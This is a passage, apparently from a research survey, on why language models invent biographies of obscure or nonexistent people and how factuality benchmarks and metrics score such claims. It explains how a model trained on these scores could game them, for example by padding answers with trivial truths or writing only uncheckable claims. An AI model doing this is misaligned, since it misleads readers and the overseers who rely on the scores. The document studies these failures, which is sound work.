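They then exchanged activations between matched questions. If the unknown-name direction makes the model decline, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity should produce refusals. Copying this value reproduced only 12% of the difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of question, and copying the value of the known-name direction reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

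Another test used things with two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that token recovered nearly all the gain, but copying only the known-name activation recovered none.

A cruder direction, the difference between the average internal states for known and unknown names, had larger effects that varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. Perhaps Llama stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect. Familiarity therefore probably influences refusals, but the two published directions account for little of that influence.

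Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even wider gap in the same Gemma model. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Yet adding a direction that also separated them perfectly made the model invent more. A second detection direction, built from typical opening words, reduced inventions from about 70% to 40%. It was about 83 degrees from the direction that produces refusals, so the two were nearly independent. In four models from three families, the cosine of this angle was between 0.12 and 0.20, where 1 would mean identical directions.

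Many of the invented names in the questions were easy to spot, such as a country called Norlandia, but some were more plausible, such as the Treaty of Valmora. A direction 15 degrees from the detection direction, towards the refusal direction, produced refusals on 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones. It caused wrong refusals on 1.8% of real questions.

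*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports the test closest to Hanswick's case. The test included invented Polish people whose names followed Polish word patterns and had about as many tokens as real ones. Classifiers could distinguish real from invented names in all four model families he studied. In the families with extra Polish training, the familiarity score also rose with the number of people who had looked up the entity on Wikipedia. This supports the idea that a name can be half-familiar.

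Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions on its own. In an experiment with an earlier set of names, steering it along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering it the opposite way reduced refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. This is again evidence of control, so Che and Li's objection applies. Qwen3-14B also had an internal signal that separated real from invented names, but it confidently invented answers to questions about obscure real entities. Its failure seems to come from what post-training did with the signal. Che and Li also mention a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and disabling several features increased hallucination.

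The kind of fact requested matters too. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 relations, such as the one between a person and an attribute, on invented subjects. Models made up answers more readily when the relation was highly linear, meaning that a simple linear formula converts the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. So a model might decline to give one fact about Hanswick and make up another. The paper shows a correlation and offers no direct evidence of the mechanism.

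Someone reading the answer cannot see any of these signals. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared methods for detecting hallucination and found that those based on wording did worst on confident confabulation, which contains no expression of doubt. Methods that used a model's internal states did better.

### When knowledge and invention appear in training

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people to observe when each ability appeared. Every person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. They varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting its training text.

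Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, but nothing about individuals.
2. Its performance stalled at that level. The stall lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. It began to connect names with the right attributes.

During the stall, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where the model has to produce the fact. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the stall disappeared. The stall was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, as celebrities do in real text.

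The model began to invent facts confidently in the third phase, when it also began to acquire knowledge. Before then, its predictions about a person it had no information about followed the general statistics, which is the best anyone can do without information. Afterwards it gave high probability to specific wrong answers, which is worse than ignorance. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each of them 1% has an average surprisal of 6.6 bits. A model that puts 50% on one birthplace at random and divides the rest equally does worse, averaging 7.6 bits.

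This overconfidence is separate from the pretraining bound, which applies even to a perfectly calibrated model. One plausible explanation is that a model that has learned to look up facts by name will also return something for a name with no facts attached. But the models were still less confident about people who were not in their training data than about people who were, and post-training could use that difference.

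Teaching a model about more people is not an easy remedy. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on new individuals, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. The models were small, with 44 million parameters by default, and their training biographies contained no statements that a fact was unknown. The timing could differ in a large model trained on all kinds of text.

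### Repetition, degenerate text and invention

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) describes three "fallback behaviors" of a model that lacks a fact. The model may repeat itself word for word, as in "He was a machinist. He was a machinist." It may produce degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with small changes, as in "He belonged to the choir. He belonged to the club." Or it may hallucinate, inventing facts as in the specimen.

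The researchers asked models for biographies and lists of facts, including lists about people who don't exist. One prompt began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist they had made up. They compared eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, and none of these models abstained. About 15% of the answers about invented people were hallucinations in models with fewer than a billion parameters, compared with over 30% in larger models, which repeated themselves less.

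Longer training had a similar effect. An early version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself, and later versions produced more correct facts and more false ones. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also generally replaced repetition with hallucination. Llama 3 70B was an exception, since its tuned version more often stopped early or changed the subject.

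Within a single long output the order reversed, and models tended to give correct facts first, then invented ones, then text that repeated a pattern, and finally exact repetition. Choosing tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one made models repeat themselves less but invent more, and invention is harder to notice.

The main prompts asked for 25 items even when fewer existed, which pushed the models to continue. But hallucinations persisted with prompts that set no fixed length and included examples of abstaining. The models tested are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The result matters for Hanswick because a model can become more fluent while it still has no information about him. A weak model's invention might be obvious because it repeats his job, but a stronger model would invent a convincing family for him.

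### Why post-training can preserve guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Under such grading, abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing, however unsure the model is.

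Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will rank higher on them than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A developer who optimizes a model for these scores rewards guessing, even if a separate test penalizes hallucination.

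They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies this to two guesses about a real stranger, using the 1-in-4 chance assumed earlier that a man like Hanswick had two children.

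| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Birthday guess (p = 1/365) | "Two children" (p = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −6.50 |

The September 2025 version of the paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence above two-thirds.

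Some national exams and earlier hallucination tests have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues want questions in the main benchmarks to state the confidence target, so that developers can't treat honesty about uncertainty as a side issue. A model with good "behavioral calibration" would answer when its chance of being right exceeded the stated target and decline otherwise.

Applying this to a whole obituary is harder, because a single false claim can make the answer wrong. The better response would usually leave out the doubtful claims, and a grader would have to decide how much credit to give a short but correct biography. The paper acknowledges that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since people also hedge, omit details and ask questions.

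No answer about an invented man's birthday can be correct, so right-or-wrong grading gives zero to both a guess and "I don't know". But benchmarks graded this way need answer keys, so their questions are mostly about things that exist, and a model rewarded for guessing on those may also guess when asked about Hanswick. A web search wouldn't remove the incentive, because if it finds nothing and the man might be real, a guess still has a slightly better expected score than abstaining.

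This explanation of why hallucination survives post-training is plausible, but the evidence for it is a calculation and a survey of benchmarks. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models under the two kinds of grading and count how often each invents a biography.

### Whether "guess" is a better word

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes the behaviour seem mad or inhuman. He compares the model to a student who doesn't know an answer on an exam. The student may guess on a multiple-choice question but will rarely make up an essay about the invention of the cotton gin, including a fake historian, because the embarrassment outweighs the tiny chance of being right. A model has no shame to stop it from guessing. On this view, guessing is the expected behaviour, and models decline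 to answer only because of post-training.

Alexander also thinks a model knows what it is doing when it guesses, and he considered calling the results lies. His evidence is that features related to deception are active during hallucination. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on a networking blog, adds that the word "hallucination" suggests nobody is responsible, which suits the companies that sell the models.

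Several readers disagreed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One preferred "confabulation", the psychological term for producing false memories or explanations without knowing they are false. People who confabulate can show different brain activity from people who remember correctly and still be unaware of any error, so an internal difference in a model doesn't necessarily mean that it knows it is guessing. Another reader pointed out that ordinary pretraining doesn't reward single guesses. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty grows as the probability of the correct token falls.

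The second objection is correct about pretraining, since a base model can spread its probability evenly over all 365 birthdays. Alexander's exam better describes post-training with right-or-wrong grading, where the model has to commit to an answer and a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank.

The dispute over whether models are aware that they are inventing facts is harder to settle. Models do have internal signals of unfamiliarity, which is some evidence that they process invented facts differently from remembered ones. But Gemma 2 2B tended to answer that it knew unfamiliar entities, and the signals researchers have isolated often have little effect on its answers. It therefore seems too strong to call most of these inventions lies.

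The word "guess" fits Hanswick less well than it fits a real machinist, whose birthday the model could happen to get right, because Hanswick is invented and has no birthday.

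## Scoring claims that no source can confirm or refute

Graders have no answer key for the life of Delbert Hanswick, so they have to look for evidence about each claim. They mark a claim supported if the evidence confirms it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence is not enough to do either. Whether a claim is verifiable depends on the evidence used, so a claim that one grader marks unverifiable may be easy for another with better sources to check.

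The choice of sources can greatly affect how many claims remain undecided. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, checked a model's answers to 200 questions from a history forum, with about 22 claims in each answer. One version of their method left 10 claims per answer undecided when it used Wikipedia and 3 when it used Google Search results. Date limits can increase the number of undecided claims. The web searches in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) covered only documents from the past year, to avoid outdated evidence. That limit is sensible for science, but it would exclude a real machinist's death notice from 2019 and could make every claim in an accurate obituary unverifiable.

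Some claims are unverifiable whatever sources exist. "Hanswick was a wonderful man" is an opinion, and "All My Sons has key themes", an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), is too vague to check. Claim 9 is different, because a membership list could settle whether a real man sang bass in his church choir. But the list may be in a church office that no search engine covers, or somebody may have thrown it away. Even if Hanswick is invented, complete enough records could in principle settle whether any man of that name ever sang in a choir.

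Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in enough detail to identify the people and things involved. Claim 9 meets that definition, although a search for evidence will lead to the verdict "unverifiable". Here, "unverifiable" refers to that verdict unless the text says otherwise.

### When a missing record is evidence

A source is silent on a claim if it neither confirms nor contradicts it. The judge that compares claims with evidence is usually a language model, and it may mistake silence for contradiction. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) therefore told their judge to refute a claim only if the evidence explicitly stated something incompatible with it. For example, a source that says a school opened in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but a source that mentions only the school's location and art courses does not.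 Their software also changed verdicts from refuted to unverifiable if the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) likewise instructs its judge to call a claim unverifiable when the evidence is silent.

Disagreement over what counts as a hallucination also affects how graders treat unverifiable claims. Under the grading rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a detail does not contradict the reference answer just because the answer omits it. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* classifies claims that no trustworthy source supports as "unverifiability hallucination".

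As with John Major's supposed fall into a pond, silence can still be evidence if the source would probably have mentioned a true claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and let c be the probability that the source mentions it if it is true. If the source never mentions false claims, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose p is 0.5. An official list of US senators has a c of perhaps 0.999, so a supposed senator who is missing from it has only a 0.1% chance of being real. If a web search has a 2% chance of finding a true claim about a private man's choir, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 49.5%. (All these figures are made up.)

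In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) rely on complete records of this kind. In one test, they ask for a senator who represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and the correct answer is always that there was none. In another, they ask about a famous meeting between two people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Their birth and death dates rule out the meeting without any record that it did not happen.

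Intermediate cases require judgment. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven of them, the annotators had found the error only after reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page lacked something it should have mentioned. One claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other, which is fairly good evidence against the credit. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which a short article could easily leave out. The annotators were wrong about a third claim, that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. His page did not say so, but the newspaper's page did.

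### Extracting, searching and judging

Most automatic methods for scoring long texts have three steps. They extract separate claims from the text, retrieve evidence, and have a model judge each claim against it. The methods differ in what they do when the evidence settles nothing:

| Method | What it checks | Usual evidence | Unsettled claims in the main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Single facts | Wikipedia | Count as not supported |
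| SAFE (2024) | Single facts, reworded to stand alone | Google Search | Count as not supported |
| VeriScore (2024) | Claims of a checkable form | Google Search | Count as unsupported, with contradicted claims |
| FactReasoner (2025) | Single facts | Wikipedia or Google Search | Not counted as supported, but reported separately |
| ElementCheck (2026) | Whole sentences, and parts of complex ones | Google Search | Grouped with refuted ones after a further search of complex sentences; three-way results also given |

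FActScore is the share of facts in a biography that a chosen source supports, averaged over the biographies a model agrees to write. Min and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether a fact is true in an absolute sense. They took 183 people from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages, which excluded anyone like Hanswick. Even among these people, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as they became rarer in training text. These scores are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT and are weak evidence about current models.

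SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, extended the method to other subjects. It rewords claims so that each makes sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google searches. When Song and colleagues applied the relevance check to five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice and fiction when it extracts claims. Song and colleagues first had people judge 320 claims against search results. The annotators rated 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the final metric combines contradicted and inconclusive claims. The researchers also tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to settle, and the full web page confirmed another. Further searching on the other 12 produced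 only a weak contradiction of one. So more careful checking, at least on the web, would not have shown the inconclusive claims to be mostly false.

FactReasoner gives each claim a starting probability of 0.5, then raises or lowers it according to how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts the claim. If one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, the result is 0.32. A claim counts as supported if its probability exceeds 0.5. With no relevant passages, claim 3 would stay at 0.5, which is a starting value and not an estimate of the share of men like Hanswick who come from Dayton. The earlier made-up figure for that share was 1 in 64.

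*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole where possible, because splitting them may distort their meaning. Its program maps which people and things a sentence connects, then checks simple sentences directly and complex ones part by part. If any part remains unsettled, the program writes a more specific claim about it and searches again. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, applying this second search to every kind of sentence raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of search results from 10 to 20 instead lowered the share to 11%. A second search can find evidence that the first one missed, but it can't help when no record of the person exists.

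### The specimen's scores

Suppose a grader uses an encyclopedia and a web search, and neither mentions Hanswick. Claim 11 (Dayton is in Ohio) is supported, claim 12 (the war ended in 1946) is refuted, and the ten claims about Hanswick are unverifiable. The table gives the scores with and without claims 11 and 12.

| Measure | All 12 claims | Only the 10 about Hanswick |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over settled claims: supported / (supported + refuted) | 1/2 = 50% | 0/0, undefined |
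| True rate: supported / all | 8.3% | 0% |
| False rate: refuted / all | 8.3% | 0% |
| Unverifiable rate: unverifiable / all | 83.3% | 100% |
| F1@K, with K = 26 | 5.3% | 0% |

The true rate is the fraction that FActScore uses. Other studies also call it "precision", so two papers can report very different precision for the same text. F1@K, which VeriScore took from SAFE, combines this fraction P with a measure of detail, R. If S is the number of supported claims,

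R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks for detail. Song and colleagues set K to 26 for biographies, the median number of claims in the responses they tested. Scores depend on K, and *HalluLens* (2025) quotes a score for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178.

Precision over settled claims depends only on two statements, neither of which is about Hanswick. If the model had written 1945 instead of 1946, precision would be 100%, even though the text would still contain ten invented claims. An accurate obituary of an equally obscure real man would also score 100%. Without those two statements, precision is undefined, and a program that averages precision over many texts has to either skip this one or assign it a number. If the program skips the text, a wholly invented obituary has no effect on the model's average.

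Scoring sentences instead of claims also changes the result. The specimen has seven sentences. The false date should make the third sentence refuted, and the other six are unsettled. Dayton's location no longer earns credit because it is in the same sentence as Hanswick's birth. Precision over settled sentences is therefore 0%, compared with 50% for claims.

FactReasoner also offers a score based on entropy, the average of −P log P over all claims, where P is a claim's probability of being true. A score near 0 is meant to indicate a truthful text. If the two claims about the world are certain, the specimen scores about 0.125 with base-10 logarithms. Marinescu and colleagues state that claims certain to be false would push the score towards infinity, but their printed formula gives 0 for such claims. A text of twelve proven falsehoods would therefore score 0, which is better than the specimen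 and the same as a text of twelve proven truths.

### What training on each score would reward

A model trained to maximize one of these scores might learn to raise it without becoming more accurate. Invented private details don't lower precision over settled claims. A model could also raise the specimen's precision from 50% to 90% by adding eight true statements about Ohio. *Core* (2024) describes two such tricks, stating trivial truths and repeating safe claims in different words, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

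Minimizing the false rate alone would reward text that nobody can check. Hanswick's ten claims have a false rate of zero, and a model could achieve that every time by writing only about obscure people. Minimizing the unverifiable rate instead would reward replacing "he worked as a machinist" with "he was president of the United States", because a grader can refute the second claim.

Maximizing the true rate would discourage invention, because unsupported claims lower the rate. But it would equally discourage accurate statements about people who left few records. Adding the eight facts about Ohio would also still raise the rate from 8.3% to 45%. F1@K also rewards length until the model reaches K supported claims.

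*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods, including FactGRPO, which uses such training. Its reward includes the term S/(1 + T), where T is the total number of claims. For the specimen this is 1/13, or about 0.08, and adding the eight facts about Ohio would raise it to 9/21, or about 0.43. A separate term is meant to keep the answer relevant, but 36% of the biographies from the reproduced model contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that gave long answers.

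Amatya and colleagues ran only a tenth of FactGRPO's published training, so their results are weak evidence about the full method. They also found that the choice of evidence, the value of K and the judge each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did, which is a greater concern for anyone comparing models.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim is a more promising approach. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a model 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, correct or not. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of counting as correct is above 60%. If unverifiable claims count as incorrect, the specimen scores 1 − 12 × 0.6 = −6.2 points. Answers that fail a check for relevance or format receive −1, which should discourage padding. The model also gives a confidence for each claim, so a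 program can remove the doubtful ones before anyone reads the answer. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%. However, true claims about a real machinist still lower the score if the checker can't find support for them.

Situation D avoids much of this difficulty because the family's notes can serve as the evidence. The scoring in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) fits it well, since K is the number of facts supplied. If the notes supply nine facts about Hanswick, and the model states all nine and adds the claim about the choir, precision is 9/10 and recall is 9/9.

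### An encyclopedia written from memory

Biography tests like FActScore start from a list of people who have Wikipedia pages. LLMpedia lets the model choose its own subjects, so it covers many more subjects that are hard to check. For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without a search tool. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Every model began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The links in each article supplied subjects for later ones, after a filter removed duplicates and terms too general to need an article.

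A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page or, in a separate test, against up to three pages from the rest of the web. For the web pages, the researchers drew up a list of 133 websites, such as encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini. In it, "links" means the number of steps from the article on Bush.

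| Articles | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link, Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 links, Wikipedia | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 links, Wikipedia | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 links, Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
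| Sampled subjects absent from Wikipedia, web | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Precision over settled claims stays between 96.5% and 98.7% in every row, so it doesn't show the decline in support. Comparisons between models have the same problem. On subjects that all three models had chosen, 79.1% of Llama's claims were supported, compared with only 64.5% on a sample of its own choices, but its precision fell by just 1.1 points.

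Saeed and Razniewski attribute the decline to gaps in the evidence, since the share of refuted claims barely changes. They think the model produces true claims that the sources don't cover. That may be partly right, but invented claims about obscure subjects would produce the same pattern, because sources seldom refute them. If the judge's verdicts are correct, between 68.4% and about 99% of the claims in the random sample were true. The share could be near 99% only if the uncovered claims were about as accurate as the covered ones. That seems unlikely, since facts that many sources repeat are also easier for a model to learn.

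The results beyond Wikipedia omit the subjects most like Hanswick, because the percentages exclude the 122 of 433 articles for which the web search found no usable evidence. If every claim in those articles counted as unverifiable, the supported share would drop from 57.6% to about 41%, and the unverifiable share would rise to about 58%. The judge's error types include "fabricated entity", for something that does not exist. But under the rule about silence, the judge could apply that label to Hanswick only if a source explicitly said he did not exist.

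To validate the judge, a human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the supported verdicts, 81.8% of the refuted ones and 93.9% of the unverifiable ones. In a further check of 30 verdicts based on web evidence, agreement on refuted claims was only 70%. The paper also reports that the annotator classed 24 of the 99 claims as refuted, but agreeing with 81.8% of the 33 refuted verdicts means classing at least 27 claims that way.

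Agreement of 93.9% on unverifiable claims is good, but the refuted share is so small that even a low error rate matters. If the judge were wrong about 6% of the unverifiable claims in the random sample, those errors would make up 1.9% of all claims, more than the entire refuted share. The low refuted share is therefore less certain than the finding that about 30% of claims were unverifiable.

The researchers also compared GPT-5-mini with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims in LLMpedia and 79.1% of Grokipedia's, although Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. Even on these well-documented subjects, unverifiable claims (13.3% for LLMpedia and 19.1% for Grokipedia) far outnumbered refuted ones (0.8% and 1.8%).

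### Evidence about the wrong person

LLMpedia's evidence search uses only the subject's name, so that the article can't influence which evidence the judge receives, but the search may find someone else with the same name. Suppose it returned a page about a Canadian hockey player called Delbert Hanswick. The judge might then refute the claim about Dayton because the player was born in Toronto, and support the claim about two children because the player also had two. Neither verdict would be based on evidence about the machinist. Saeed and Razniewski do not report how often this happens, but they acknowledge a related problem in the articles themselves, where two places called Dresden can end up as one subject.

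Checking claims separately can also give a false biography a perfect score. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the text gets a FActScore of 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

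Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share and gave five models search results for each. Four of the models often combined different people into one biography. To measure this, Chiang and Lee grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, found the Wikipedia page that best fit the group, and checked all the claims against that page. The score of a biography that combined three men called John Hemming dropped from 100% to 71%. For the two models that mixed people most often in the human evaluation, the revised scores were 8% to 16% lower than FActScore.

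This correction works well when a text mixes up real people. For an invented person, the best-fitting page is about somebody else, and a few chance matches could raise the text's score. A checker using this method on Hanswick would need to be able to conclude that no page was about him.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Consistency checks need no outside evidence. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, has a model answer the same prompt several times and tests whether the other answers support each sentence of the first. The answers should agree on facts the model has learned well and vary where it is guessing. Min and colleagues point out that the method requires access to the model that wrote the text, which a reader who finds an obituary online may not have.

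Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same year, measures the variation after grouping answers with the same meaning. "Born in Dayton" and "a native of Dayton" count as one answer. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model, asked ten times where Hanswick was born, answers Dayton three times, Toledo three times, Akron twice and Cleveland twice. The entropy of these answers is about 1.97 bits. If it answered Dayton every time, the entropy would be 0. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so this check would have flagged them without using his real birthday.

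These methods can therefore detect many arbitrary guesses about people who have no record, where evidence searches fail. But they detect instability, and a model can give the same false answer every time. A model would pass if it always dated the end of the war to 1946, put nearly every retired machinist in a choir because that is the most likely continuation, or kept reusing the same invented name. A temperature of 0, the setting used to generate LLMpedia's articles, also makes repeated answers nearly identical even when the model is unsure.

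Consistency checks also can't distinguish requested fiction from fabrication. In situation B, someone who asks for ten sample obituaries wants ten different people, so high entropy is a sign of success. In situation C, the same variation suggests the model is inventing a life it was supposed to report. Low entropy doesn't show that a claim is factual either, because a model will probably give Sherlock Holmes the same Baker Street address every time.

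A checker that also read the user's request could treat the two situations differently. VeriScore already does something similar with stories. It extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's responses to creative-writing prompts, compared with 2.08 for biographies. A sample obituary reads much more like a biography than a story, and it is unknown how the extractor would treat one. If somebody copies the obituary out of the chat, the checker no longer has the request, and the sample from situation B may be identical to the fabricated answer from situation C.

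## Testing models with people who do not exist

A researcher can avoid searching for evidence by asking a model about a person she has invented. If she makes up the name Delbert Hanswick and asks who he was, any biography the model presents as fact is a failure, whether one calls its claims false or says that they have no truth value. The grader only has to decide whether the answer treats Hanswick as a real man.

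### Invented species, shops and disasters

*HalluLens* includes a test of this kind, NonExistentRefusal, although none of its subjects are people. In the first part, the researchers mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and kept combinations that were missing from a reference list. They made 2,000 names of each kind, including *Penapis lusitanica* for an animal. For the second part, language models proposed 1,950 names of businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and the researchers used a web search to catch any that existed. Because models often recognized their own invented names as fake, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them.

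Another model then judged whether each answer treated the subject as real, and the share that did is the false acceptance rate. Averaged over the two parts, this rate ranged from 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 42.3%. All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the businesses, events and brands. GPT-4o's rate was 65.9% for the mixed names and 18.7% for the others.

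Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger set of 62,411 names for *PHANTOMBENCH*. They made technical terms by splicing words together, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, which produced "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They removed people from one of their sources to avoid privacy problems, and the benchmark has no category for people.

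They asked each model whether the thing existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or could be found. An answer counted as a hallucination unless the model abstained, for example by expressing doubt, asking for context or pointing out a problem with the question. The table gives hallucination rates for a sample of the events, places and works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
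|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

Most of these models did much better when asked whether a person existed. "Where was Delbert Hanswick born?" presupposes that he existed, and a model that would express doubt if asked whether he had lived may still name a town. Larger models did not always do better, as Qwen 3 32B invented more than the 14B version.

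An abstention can also contain inventions. Asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 8B said no such event seemed to be well documented, then added a false story about a train derailment that had grounded a plane in Atlanta. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false or invented statements in 17% of them. A model could similarly decline to describe Hanswick, then invent another Hanswick the user might have meant.

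### Nonexistent things as a stand-in for rare ones

A model's behaviour towards invented names matters more if it treats obscure real ones similarly. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about rare things, which appeared at most 15 times in a large collection of web text, and common things, which appeared at least 500 times. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for nonexistent things had a correlation of 0.777 with the rates for rare things, but only 0.306 with the rates for common things.

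The models also abstained in similar ways when asked about nonexistent and rare things. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting a misspelling, and measured how much the mix of types differed on a scale from 0 to 1. The median difference was 0.09 between nonexistent and rare things, and 0.43 between nonexistent and common things.

This is good evidence that invented names can help predict how models handle obscure terms and events. The same is probably true of obscure people, but the study didn't test them. The result is less welcome for a real machinist. If a model treats him much as it treats Hanswick, it will either invent a life for both or decline to describe both, even if its training data included the real man's death notice.

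### Proving that a name has no bearer

The test designer has to know that the subject doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen counted a name as nonexistent if it appeared nowhere in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This check removed 28% of the 109,573 names they had generated, so recombining real words often produces something real. They later had a model with a search tool check 2,260 of the remaining names, and it flagged 4.6% as existing. Leaving those out barely changed the results.

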